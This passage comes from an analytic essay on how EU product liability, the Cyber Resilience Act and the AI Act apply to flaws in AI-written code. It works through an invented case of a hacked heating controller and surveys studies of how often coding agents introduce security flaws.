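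The emergency repair is a pure economic loss, so the heating company cannot recover its cost under the directive, and generally cannot under negligence law either. The licence puts the cost of repairs on the user, and if a German court set aside its disclaimer, the volunteer would probably still be liable only for gross negligence. The Cyber Resilience Act also imposes no duty that the company could accuse the volunteer of breaching.

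Even a successful claim would be worth little, because hardly any volunteer has €1.2 million. The result is also less harsh than it sounds. If using a free login library saved the company the €60,000 it would have cost to write its own, the company could have spent €200 of that on testing a second controller. The repair cost twenty times what the company saved, but only the company both knew how many controllers it had sold and could have tested them.

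### If the volunteer sells the library

Now suppose the same person sells the same library to the heating company for €2,000, and everything else stays the same.

The seller can now be strictly liable for the burst pipes as the manufacturer of a defective component, so the heating company can share the €9,000 with the seller.

The case is more complicated if the seller delivers source code. In a footnote to the March draft, the Commission took the position that code itself is not a product under the Product Liability Directive, so companies selling it can be liable only under national tort law. This conflicts with Brenner's view that the supplier of source code can be liable for it as a component. The footnote is weak authority because the Commission also stated in the draft that its guidance does not apply to other EU laws. If courts follow it anyway, the family's right to sue the seller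 under the directive could depend on whether someone compiled the file before sending it.

The repair bill changes more, because the heating company now has a sales contract. If it bought the library in December 2027, a claim in March 2029 is within Germany's two-year limit. The law presumes that the seller is at fault, and a seller who only skimmed the change will struggle to prove otherwise. A broad exclusion of liability in the standard terms would probably fail. So someone who charged €2,000 for the library could owe €1.2 million.

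German law gives the seller one more defence. If both sides are commercial traders, the buyer must inspect goods promptly and report any defect that a proper inspection would reveal, or lose its claims. A court might decide that a proper inspection would have included a second controller, which would leave the heating company with the bill.

The seller would also have a manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act for versions first sold after 11 December 2027. A free edition from the same seller would remain outside the Act, even if it contained the same faulty check. Treating identical code so differently is a little arbitrary, but a price is easy to verify and gives the seller money for testing or insurance.

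### Whether an AI provider can use the same argument

The terms of service for coding tools, like open-source licences, make the user bear the risk of using the code. But the reasons for protecting volunteers mostly do not apply to AI providers. A provider charges for its tool, so it could raise its prices if liability raised its costs, which a volunteer who gives code away cannot do. The provider may not know which product a login check will end up in, but it has separate terms for business customers, so it knows that companies sell what the tool writes.

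Nevertheless, a provider can benefit from the volunteers' exemption. Its defence is much stronger when its code reaches the controller through a volunteer's free library than when the heating company's own engineers use the tool, even though the model, the code and the burst pipes are the same in both cases.

A claim that the coding tool is defective remains possible but is rarely worth bringing, so in practice no upstream party pays. The family still gets its money from the heating company, but the provider faces no pressure over flaws that reach products this way. Lawmakers could change this without making the volunteer liable by letting a product maker claim directly from the provider whose tool wrote the faulty code, though the product maker would have to prove which tool that was.

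Open-source organisations ask for limited protection. In *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act*, the Open Source Initiative accepted that excluding all open-source software would create a "significant loophole" for companies that pose as open source. It wanted lawmakers to exclude the open development of software, which is close to what they did. Mike Milinkovich, who runs the Eclipse Foundation, was "pleased with the outcome", according to TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act*.

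Gentoo and NetBSD, which both publish free operating systems, banned AI-written contributions in 2024. Other projects accept them if a person takes responsibility for them or discloses the AI's help. A ban keeps out some code that nobody has read, but it depends on contributors being honest.

The foundations would rather have support than liability, and some support now comes from AI providers. The Eclipse Foundation reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software early access to a model that can find vulnerabilities. The EU also plans to provide public money. An annex to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) measures success partly by the share of critical components that receive help from an Open Source Maintenance Instrument. Fermigier still considers the question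 of who pays maintainers unsolved. A login library that one volunteer wrote for household gadgets would probably not be listed as a critical component before the frost.

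## The view that safety rules should do most of the work

On this view, lawmakers should put most of their effort into keeping software flaws out of people's homes and getting the remaining ones repaired quickly, because rules about who pays matter only after the pipes have burst. In the heating case, the family may wait a year or more for its €9,000, and the businesses bear nearly all of their €1.6 million loss themselves.

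A duty to make a product secure applies on the day of sale, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It protects the hotel chain as much as the family, because a controller that rejects a stranger's token keeps the heat on in both buildings. It also works against an uninsured app builder with no savings, because an authority can still take the app off the market. Like strict liability, the duty is the same whether a model, an employee or someone on the internet wrote the login check.

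Customers cannot enforce software safety themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, responds to two problems: products have many vulnerabilities and unreliable updates, and users lack the information to choose secure ones. Someone comparing two controllers in a shop can see the price but not the login check, so a company gains few sales by testing it properly.

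### What a product maker has to do

The Act applies to hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Before selling a product, the maker must assess its cybersecurity risks, taking into account how, where and for how long people will use it. The maker must then use the assessment in designing, producing and maintaining the product.

Cost plays a smaller part here than in Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Orrick explains that under the European Commission's guidance of July 2026, the maker must measure risks against the level of security the Act requires, not against its own commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures cannot reduce a risk enough, the maker may have to change the product's design or purpose.

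The product must protect against unauthorised access and have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. It should install security updates automatically by default where that makes sense, which is usually the case for consumer products.

Under Article 13(5), the maker must exercise due diligence when it builds in other people's components, including free ones. If the maker finds a vulnerability in a component, Article 13(6) requires it to fix the flaw, tell whoever maintains the component, and share any fix it has written. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the maker need not tell the maintainer if the maintainer already knows or the component no longer has one.

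The safety rules don't require anyone to tell an AI provider about a flaw its model wrote. If the flaw is in a library, the warning goes to the volunteer who maintains the library. If the software maker's own engineers used the model, there is no outside component, and so no outside maintainer to warn. The model may keep writing the same flaw for other customers.

After the sale, the maker must handle vulnerabilities for a support period that reflects how long people will use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the product has a shorter life. Security updates are normally free, and each one must remain available for at least ten years after its release. Buyers must be able to see the month and year support ends. The maker must also keep testing the product, and Orrick notes that repeating the same tests unchanged is not enough.

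The maker must keep the technical documentation for ten years or the support period, whichever is longer. The documentation includes the risk assessment, the test reports and a list of components. The Act does not require the maker to record whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

For most products, the maker checks its own compliance and attaches the CE marking, which indicates that the product meets EU rules. Stricter procedures apply to "important" products such as password managers and smart door locks. A heating controller is probably not in this group, because its main function is to control the temperature. Including a component from a stricter category, such as a login system, does not subject the whole product to the stricter procedure. So in most cases, no outsider examines a controller before it goes on sale.

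### Reporting, fines and the first three months

Article 14 requires a maker to report attacks that use a vulnerability in its product and severe incidents that affect the product's security, such as a break-in to the system that sends out updates. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, the maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a correction becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notification.

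The maker files one online report, which goes to both ENISA and a national cyber emergency team. The national team normally passes it on to the teams in other countries where the product is sold. The maker must also tell affected users about the problem and how to protect themselves. If it doesn't tell them in time, the national team can.

These reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, while most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. They also cover products that were already on the market (Jones Day, 2026). According to Addleshaw Goddard, they continue after the support period ends, so a maker may have to report an attack on an old product that it no longer has to repair.

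A breach of the main security requirements, or of a maker's duties under Articles 13 and 14, can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for misleading an authority is €5 million or 1%. Authorities must consider the company's size and the seriousness of the breach, so a small maker should expect a much lower fine. Small firms cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but according to TechInformed, they can be fined for missing the later ones.

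ENISA had the reporting platform ready just in time. On 4 September, one week before the reporting duty began, it named the national teams that would receive the reports, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu (*ENISA Published the List of Coordinating CSIRTs for All 27 Member States*, 2026). Companies learned the platform's address on 10 September (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026). Markovic confirmed on 14 September that the platform was running (*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026).

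At the start, companies could not connect their own systems to the platform, so someone had to enter each report by hand. ENISA also postponed voluntary reports without giving a date. This delay matters because a latent flaw that nobody has exploited yet can reach the platform only through a voluntary report.

ENISA does not appear to have published the number of reports so far. Its first report on trends and the Commission's assessment of the platform are due by September 2028. The Commission must evaluate the whole Act by December 2030, almost two years after the attack in the heating case. For now, the claim that these rules prevent harm is based mostly on how they are designed.

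### Software that runs on someone else's computer

The Act covers products, and under the July guidance software is a product only if the user obtains it and runs it on their own systems. A program that customers use only through a browser normally falls outside the Act. However, the Act does cover remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the product's maker designed that processing or is responsible for it.

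| Software | Under the Cyber Resilience Act? |
|---|---|
| App that a customer installs on a phone | Yes |
| Maker's server that connects the phone to the heating controller | Yes, as part of the controller |
| Bookkeeping program that customers use only in a browser | No |
| Coding tool that a programmer installs | Yes, for the tool's own security |
| Coding assistant that a programmer uses only in a browser | No |

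A company can therefore have an agent write an entire bookkeeping service and owe none of the duties described above. Lawmakers left such services largely to the NIS2 directive, which sets security duties for medium-sized and larger cloud companies. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains that some cloud services may have to comply with both laws, while a browser-only service from a two-person firm may have to comply with neither.

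The Product Liability Directive also covers programs that run only in a browser. If one injures someone, its maker can be strictly liable even if the Cyber Resilience Act never required the maker to test it.

The table also shows that the Act requires little of AI providers. The maker of an installed coding tool must stop attackers from taking over the tool. But the code the tool writes for a customer is probably not part of the tool, so the Act does not set a standard for the code's quality.

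### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act may not provide such a standard, because its strictest duties depend on what an AI system is for, and writing software is not one of the listed purposes.

Under Article 6, an AI system is "high-risk" if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws. It is also high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. A general coding assistant does none of these things, but it could become high-risk if an employer used it to judge its programmers' performance, because Annex III includes monitoring workers.

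The finished code usually falls outside the Act. Annex III includes AI safety components in the supply of heating, so a model that keeps a city's heating network within safe limits could be high-risk. The heating controller has no AI running in it, so the Act would not cover it.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the European Parliament (2026) approved on 16 June 2026, amended the EU AI Act. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties without cancelling any that already applied. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

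Companies that supply general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, whatever their customers use the models for. Under Article 53, they must document the model, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build AI systems with it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that builds a coding tool on someone else's model can use this information. The heating company has no right to the information because it builds controllers, not AI systems.

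Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include serious harms that can spread widely through the supply chain. A flaw that one model writes into thousands of products might qualify. However, accidental flaws in everyday software are not among the four risks that these providers must always examine under the EU's code of practice: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

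Article 25 comes closest to a duty between a supplier and a product maker. A company that makes a high-risk AI system must agree in writing with its suppliers of tools and components on what information and technical help they will provide so that it can comply. Someone who builds software for sorting job applications could use this rule to get test results from the firm that supplies the ranking component. It is less clear whether the rule covers a coding tool that wrote part of the software but is not inside it. People who give components away under a free licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The rule does not help the heating company, because its product is not a high-risk AI system.

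Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form. Mills reports that the article has applied since 2 August 2026, with a short grace period on marking for generative systems that were already on the market. Source code is text in the ordinary sense, and the article does not exclude it. But lawmakers were mainly worried about deception, such as fake news and impersonation, and code such as a login check does not deceive anyone. The article also exempts tools that only help with standard editing. That exception might cover a tool that completes a line of code, but it is unlikely to cover an agent that writes a library.

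Even if the duty covers code, it would do little about latent flaws. The mark would show only that an AI produced the code, not whether the code is safe. The programmer also does not have to preserve the mark, and it may well disappear when someone turns the code into a working program.

### The heating controllers in January 2028 and March 2029

The heating company starts selling its controllers in January 2028, a few weeks after the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin. By then it must have finished its risk assessment, checked the volunteer's library, prepared the documentation and attached the CE marking. If people normally keep a heating controller for twelve years, the company should promise support until about January 2040. A promise that ended in January 2033 would meet the five-year minimum but would be too short.

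The company has not broken the rule against known exploitable vulnerabilities, because nobody knows about the missing check. It has probably broken the requirement to protect against unauthorised access, since any owner's token gives access to every controller. A proper risk assessment should have led it to the flaw, because once a company lists "a stranger turns off the heating" as a risk, trying one controller's token on another is an obvious test.

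If the company had sold a controller in early December 2027, the main duties would not have applied to that unit, even if it contained the same login check. A later substantial modification would have triggered those duties, but the Cybersecurity Coalition notes that under the July guidance they would have applied only to the modified part.

The attack in March 2029 triggers the reporting duties. The 24 hours start when the company becomes "aware", which the guidance interprets in line with data protection law, where a company is aware once it is reasonably certain of a breach. The first complaint about a cold flat would not be enough. If the engineers work out at 8 a.m. on Monday 5 March how the attacker got in, the company has to act as follows:

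- By 8 a.m. on Tuesday 6 March, it sends the early warning and names the countries where it knows the controllers are on sale.
- By 8 a.m. on Thursday 8 March, it describes the product, the flaw and any protective measures.
- During the same days, it warns its customers and explains what they can do, such as disconnecting the controller from the internet and setting the heating by hand.
- It repairs the flaw without delay and tells the volunteer, with a copy of the correction.
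- If the correction is ready on Monday 12 March, the final report is due by 26 March.

The €1.2 million emergency repair is therefore legally required, and the company could not have saved the money by leaving the controllers as they were.

The warning comes too late for a family whose pipes burst on the first night, but it may protect people in countries the attacker has not reached. Other companies that use the same library must repair their products once they learn of the flaw, but they have to report it only if someone has exploited it in their own product.

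### A library with no history

The duty to choose components carefully is important for AI-written code, yet the Act does not define "due diligence". Recital 34 suggests four checks and leaves it to the maker to choose "one or more" of them, depending on the risk. For the volunteer's library in January 2028, they would have produced the following:

- *Does the component have a CE marking?* It does not, because the volunteer gives it away outside any business.
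- *Does it receive regular security updates?* The login check is two months old, so there is almost no record to examine.
- *Does a public database list any vulnerabilities?* There are none, because nobody has found the flaw.
- *Does it pass additional security tests?* A test with two controllers would have revealed the problem.

Only the last of the four checks could have found the flaw, and it is the most expensive. A company that searched a database and found nothing might honestly believe it had done its duty. Because new code rarely has any recorded flaws and coding agents write a lot of it, the cheaper checks are least effective on the code for which they matter most under the Act.

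A vague standard has some advantages. A fixed list of tests would soon be out of date and would be excessive for a component that only chooses the colour of a button. An authority could reasonably decide that a library that controls access to people's heating needs security tests every time. Technical standards may eventually clarify how much testing is enough. Until then, a small maker has to guess, and it will learn whether it guessed correctly only if somebody examines its work.

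### Someone has to notice the breach

Authorities can demand a company's documentation and carry out joint inspections, called sweeps, in which officials may buy products without identifying themselves. An inspector who bought two heating controllers could have found the flaw in an afternoon. But the inspector would first have had to choose heating controllers from all the connected products on sale in the EU, and then think of trying one controller's token on the other.

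An inspector who only reads the documents may miss the flaw. The company could truthfully show that all its tests had passed, because it never wrote one that would have exposed the flaw. The Act encourages governments to give their authorities enough skilled staff, but it cannot supply the staff or the money to pay them.

Authorities will therefore often learn that a company broke the rules only when someone exploits a hidden flaw. The threat of a fine may still make companies more careful beforehand. A maximum fine of €15 million is over 1,600 times the household's €9,000, but it deters less if companies think nobody will check.

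Safety rules also depend on the maker staying in business. A company that closes down must warn its users in advance if it can, but nobody has to take over its updates. A recital suggests that makers consider releasing their source code when support ends, which would let others repair the software.

### From a breach to a payment

A fine goes to the state, so even if the authority fined the heating company the full €15 million, none of it would go to the family for a plumber or to the hotel chain for its lost bookings. A large fine could also leave a financially weak company with less money to compensate the people it had harmed.

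The reply is that safety rules make claims easier to win. If the company broke the rules, the court can presume that its product was defective, and the company must already have the risk assessment and test reports that the family would ask to see. The company need not fear reporting itself, because under Article 17 a notification alone does not increase its liability. Consumer associations can also bring collective actions over breaches that harm many people.

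This reply works well for the family, who already had a fairly strong claim. The hotel chain has more to gain, because it has almost no other claim once its contract claim has failed. In Germany, a person can sometimes recover purely financial losses from someone who negligently broke a law meant to protect that person. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2023 that EU rules on approving cars also protect individual buyers. Germany's highest civil court then allowed buyers of diesel cars with illegal emissions controls to claim 5% to 15% of the price, even if the manufacturer had only been negligent.

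The hotel chain could try the same argument, since the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to improve security for businesses as well as consumers. The case would be difficult because a month of cancelled bookings is a less direct loss than a car worth less than the buyer paid, and no court appears to have decided whether the Act protects individual buyers. If a court ruled that it does, the safety rules could help buyers recover a kind of loss that the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

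The two sets of rules also stop applying at different times. If the company supports its controllers until January 2040, it must still repair a dangerous login check in 2039, but a family whose pipes burst that winter could not claim under the directive, because the right to claim would have expired in January 2038. If a device has only five years of support, liability lasts longer than the duty to repair. The maker can stop sending corrections in the sixth year but remains strictly liable until the tenth for a flaw that was there from the start, so it has a financial reason to keep repairing the device after the safety rules no longer require it.

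## How often AI-written code is flawed, and how long the flaws last

People who want special rules for AI-written code usually believe it contains more flaws than human code, or that its flaws spread differently. Their opponents think it is ordinary code in larger amounts, and that existing rules can handle it.

The claim that AI leads to more flaws and the claim that it doesn't lower code quality could both be partly right, because more code brings more flaws even if its quality stays the same. Suppose 1% of a company's changes contain a latent flaw. The company would release ten flaws a month if it made 1,000 changes, and thirty if it made 3,000. Lawmakers should care about the cause, because a higher flaw rate is a reason to demand better models, while a higher volume of code is mainly a reason to demand more testing.

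### Warnings in code that carries an AI label

The simplest way to measure flaws is to take code labelled as AI-written and run a scanner on it, a program that searches for known risky patterns. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, did this with 7,703 GitHub files whose comments credited an AI tool. The scanner found at least one possible security weakness in 12.1% of them. Python files had the highest rate, at 16% to 18.5%, compared with about 9% for JavaScript files.

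The study scanned no human-written files for comparison, so readers can't tell from it whether 12.1% is high. The files are also old, dating from February 2024 or earlier, and ChatGPT accounts for more than nine in ten of them.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used a newer and much larger sample of about 302,600 changes made by five AI coding tools in 6,299 projects. The researchers scanned the code before and after each change to separate new problems from old ones. About 1.7% of the changes introduced a possible security problem. This is much lower than the 12.1% found for whole files, but the figures do not conflict, because a single change is usually much smaller than a file. The tools added about 1.5 security problems for every one they removed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 warnings of all kinds by hand and found that about 14% were false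 alarms. This study also has no comparison with human-written code.

How often AI-written code is flawed depends heavily on the model. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four of Anthropic's Claude models the same 26 Python tasks, at least ten times each. Opus 4.8 produced a first draft without any scanner warning 54% of the time, and Haiku 4.5 only 31% of the time. Newer models were not always better, since Sonnet 5 managed 35% and the older Sonnet 4.6 managed 47%. The tasks come from a collection designed to provoke security mistakes, so these percentages are a poor guide to everyday work, but they do suggest that a single flaw rate for all AI models would not be very informative.

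### Agents and people in the same projects

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and compared the lines added by coding agents with those people added to the same projects. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the people's.

| What the study measured | Agents' code compared with people's | Statistically clear? |
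|---|---|---|
| Later changes of any kind | 11% more | No |
| Later changes that correct a fault | 49% more | Yes |
| Later changes that fix a security flaw | 20% more | No |
| Serious scanner warnings per line | 51% more | Yes |
| Serious warnings about outside libraries, per line that adds or updates them | 15% more | Yes |

The margins of error are wide. For example, the data are consistent with anywhere from 5% to 112% more corrections. More corrections could mean that agents make more mistakes or that someone notices their mistakes sooner. The scanner warnings suggest that agents make more mistakes.

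Some of the "human" code probably contains unlabelled AI suggestions, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. But agents and people may have worked on different tasks. Xia and Miller adjusted for file type but could not adjust for task difficulty.

The best evidence that AI has not sharply lowered code quality comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, and so did the fixes that followed them. If AI had sharply lowered code quality, at least one of these two measures would probably have risen.

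The study covers only one company, though, and its measures are coarse. People reverse a change when they notice something wrong with it, so a count of reversals misses flaws that nobody has noticed yet. The login check in the heating case would have counted as a success for sixteen months. The study also did not measure security. The company's total number of changes roughly tripled, so a flat share of bad changes means about three times as many bad changes. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than other work, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

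Neither study gave people and agents the same tasks. The earlier experiments gave the same tasks to people programming with an AI assistant and people programming without one, but the tools they used are now several generations old.

### The same flaw in many places

Flaws that repeat across unrelated projects would be a better argument for special rules than a somewhat higher flaw rate. Human programmers make mistakes too, but a new model release can change how code is written in many projects at once, and a thousand programmers are unlikely to all change their habits that suddenly.

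Wang and colleagues are usually cited for the claim that this happens, but they state it only in their paper's summary and give no figures. The same is true of their finding that flaws last longer where review is shallow.

The AI detector is a further problem, because its published error rates imply that it labels about 29% of human-written files as AI-written. It put the AI share of Java files in the leading projects at 25%, which false positives alone could explain. It also put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT was released only that November.

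The paper's detector attributed to AI about half of the flaws involving incorrectly escaped output and 43% of those involving weak cryptography. Random errors would not produce such a concentration, but the detector might misclassify this kind of code as AI-written because its style is repetitive. The flaws attributed to AI were about as severe as the human ones, with a median of 7.0 against 7.1 on a ten-point scale. Attackers could reach 87% of them over a network, compared with 81% of the human ones.

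Lovable, a tool that builds web apps from plain-language requests, is a clearer example of the same flaw recurring. In the spring of 2025, two engineers scanned 1,645 apps that different people had made with it. In 170 of them, a stranger could read data such as users' names and email addresses because the apps' databases lacked proper access rules. Lovable disputed the resulting CVE, an entry in a public list of software vulnerabilities, on the ground that each customer is responsible for protecting their own app's data. Coding tools' terms of service place responsibility on the customer in the same way.

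Agents can also copy flaws within a project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from places in real C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once occurred, and asked agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one with safe similar code elsewhere in the project and one with unsafe similar code. The share of secure results was 35.4% lower on average when the similar code was unsafe. In 96 simpler tasks that involved building a web service next to existing ones, insecure existing services reduced the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4%.

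This experiment improves on the scanner studies because the researchers confirmed the flaws by attacking the finished programs and included recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When asked to review their own work, the agents could identify the flaw in about 70% of cases. A general instruction to write secure code helped but did not prevent the copying.

The sample was small, however, with twenty pairs of tasks from five projects, and every task concerned a place where a mistake was easy to make. The experiment shows that agents spread existing flaws, but not that they do so more than a new employee would, because people also imitate the code around them and no human programmers took part.

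### How long the flaws stay

Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the roughly 465,000 problems they had identified were still in the latest versions of the projects. The share varied little with age, from 21.3% of problems less than three months old to 22.8% of those more than nine months old. One possible explanation is that developers fix most problems soon or not at all, but this is only a guess because the older problems come from different projects and earlier versions of the tools.

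Most of these problems are harmless. Nearly nine in ten are untidy code, such as an unused variable, which a developer may reasonably ignore. The survival figure counts these together with security flaws.

Individual cases show the delays more clearly. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting data from websites, the coding agent Devin used a variable that did not exist, so one function failed whenever someone called it. The maintainer fixed the error after 42 days. In a Microsoft project, a flaw that could have let an attacker send commands to a database remained for several weeks. Another of Devin's changes, from December 2024, let a program wait forever for a website to respond, and the problem was still there when the researchers looked in 2026. Since an error that stops a function from working can last six weeks, a flawed login check that still works for honest users could easily last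 for years.

A few studies compare how long AI-written and human-written code lasts, which is different from how long flaws last. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed almost 650,000 lines in 215 projects. If every accepted contribution counts equally, developers changed lines written by AI agents at a rate about 17% lower than human-written lines. If every line counts equally, the difference is no longer statistically clear, because a few very large contributions dominate the result. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) examines the same problem and tests how much the result changes when researchers compare code across projects instead of within them.

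Even a solid result here would be hard to interpret. Code may last because it is good, or because nobody has looked at it.

People seem to review code less carefully than they used to. At the company that doubled its output, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. In many of the remaining human reviews, the reviewer approved the change without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in the public projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes than for other changes. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes.

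The second number supports the view that the quantity of code is a problem. When reviewers have too much to read, they seem to pay less attention to human-written code as well. A rule that required careful review only of AI-written code would miss part of the damage.

Researchers cannot yet compare how long flaws last in AI-written code with the longest-lived flaws in human-written code. The Log4j flaw went unnoticed for eight years and Heartbleed for two. Agents began writing large amounts of code only around the middle of 2025, so most of their code is too new to contain flaws that old.

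### What the CVE counts mean

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. By 24 March 2026 it listed 78 CVEs, 43 of them of high or critical severity. The researchers had searched 46,831 security advisories, so the 78 make up less than 0.2% of those searched. According to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, nobody had tracked such cases before the project began.

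AI probably causes more than 0.2% of vulnerabilities. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, called an earlier count of 74 a lower bound. Zhao cited OpenClaw, a program that seems to be largely AI-written and has more than 300 advisories. The researchers could confirm only about 20 cases there because someone had removed most traces of AI from the code. Zhao estimated that the true total was five to ten times the count. Applied to the 78 cases, that estimate gives 390 to 780, which is still under 2% of the advisories.

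The monthly numbers rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March, Infosecurity Magazine reported. More AI-written code probably explains part of the rise, but people are also finding more flaws of every kind. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reported that monthly CVE disclosures doubled in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is changing the pace of discovery. The general total would include a flaw that a person wrote in 2019 and an AI found in 2026, which is not evidence about AI-written code.

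Some CVEs do not describe a real flaw. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) describes a GitHub repository that was the source of 55 CVEs. The security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of them, yet they had reached the US government's official database.

### Agents as repairers

Coding agents also remove flaws. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of coding agents in the repairs linked from GitHub's reviewed security advisories. They found such signs for 469 advisories, and in 448 of these the repair itself named an agent. More than half of the 469 concerned flaws of high or critical severity.

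So agents take part in serious security work, and the number of known cases is larger than Georgia Tech's count of flaws that AI introduced. But that comparison is biased in the agents' favor, because developers have less reason to hide an AI's help with a repair than its part in a flaw. The study also does not show whether the repairs worked better than human ones, or whether an agent had written some of the flaws. In Surikov's experiment, between 15% and 22% of attempted repairs introduced a new kind of scanner warning.

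*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) reports that 98.5% of the AI-written changes it examined did not alter the number of vulnerabilities in a project. The study covered only changes that nobody had discussed, and most changes by people probably don't affect that number either. The remaining 1.5% could still matter a great deal to a company that accepts 10,000 changes a year.

### Cases that affected outsiders

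Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had written none of its code. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and alter its database, which held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access keys for agents. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of being warned. The exposure does not prove that a criminal accessed the data before Wiz did.

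The Lovable apps are similar. Their users were outsiders who had probably never heard of the tool, and the flaw became known within months.

Neither case involved a long delay, and in both the flaw was in the product maker's own app, not in a component from someone else. The flaw in Cloudflare's login library was in a component, but it became known within about two months, and its CVE entry mentions no victim. The case closest to the heating controllers is an entry in Georgia Tech's list for wolfSSL, an encryption library for small devices. The researchers traced one of its flaws to Devin. To get a device's secret keys, an attacker would need physical access to it and would have to disturb its chip at the right moment, so the attack can't be carried out over the internet.

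The heating case therefore remains a prediction. It combines things that have each happened separately: an AI-written flaw in a component, the use of free components in household devices, and flaws in human-written code that stayed hidden for years.

Most flaws may never hurt anyone. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports on research into flaws that AI found in code, whether people or AI had written it. Attackers were known to have exploited about 1% of them. If the rate is similar for flaws in AI-written code, even a large increase in their number would lead to far fewer victims than the scanner studies might suggest. But one flaw in a widely used library can affect thousands of homes, so the low average is only partly reassuring.

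### What the studies would have missed

Nearly all of this research depends on labels, and people who label AI-written code may not be typical. They may be more careful than other developers, or they may be beginners who are satisfied once the program runs. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) searched GitHub's public records for messages in which developers blamed one of 17 AI tools for a fault they were fixing. It found only 914 candidates, compared with 302,600 labelled changes in a single study. Researchers mostly cannot see code inside companies, including the software in most heating controllers.

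Scanners look for dangerous commands, so they easily miss an omission like the one in the invented heating case. Among the leading flaw types that Wang and colleagues linked to AI, access control made up less than a tenth, while input handling made up more than 60%. The flaw in the heating case is therefore of a less common type, and most of these studies would not have counted it.

### A study that could settle the dispute

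Researchers could take several thousand real programming jobs and assign each at random to a professional working alone, a professional with a coding agent, or an agent by itself. The same reviewers would examine all the programs without knowing who had written them. Security testers would then attack the programs, including by trying one user's token on another user's device. The study would have to include several current models to show whether one model repeats a mistake across unrelated jobs more often than different people do. That result would also help determine who can prevent such flaws most cheaply.

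The study would have to be large. Suppose 2.7% of the human programs and 4.0% of the agents' programs had a serious flaw, the same percentages that Xia and Miller found for corrected lines. The researchers would then need about 3,000 jobs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An AI company could easily afford the study, but it would be better if someone else ran it.

To measure how long flaws last, researchers would have to record who or what wrote each piece of code on the day it was written, follow it into the products that use it, and note when someone found each flaw and whether it had already hurt anyone. A study that followed the code for as long as the Log4j flaw stayed hidden would end in 2034 at the earliest, and the models it tested would be long out of use by then.

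## What a software bill of materials can and cannot trace

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. Some companies already keep one, and from December 2027 EU law will require one for most connected products. An SBOM can show within minutes that a heating controller contains a faulty login library, but not that a coding agent wrote the library. Anyone who wants to know whether an AI wrote it usually has to rely on a label that someone may have removed.

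### The entry for the login library

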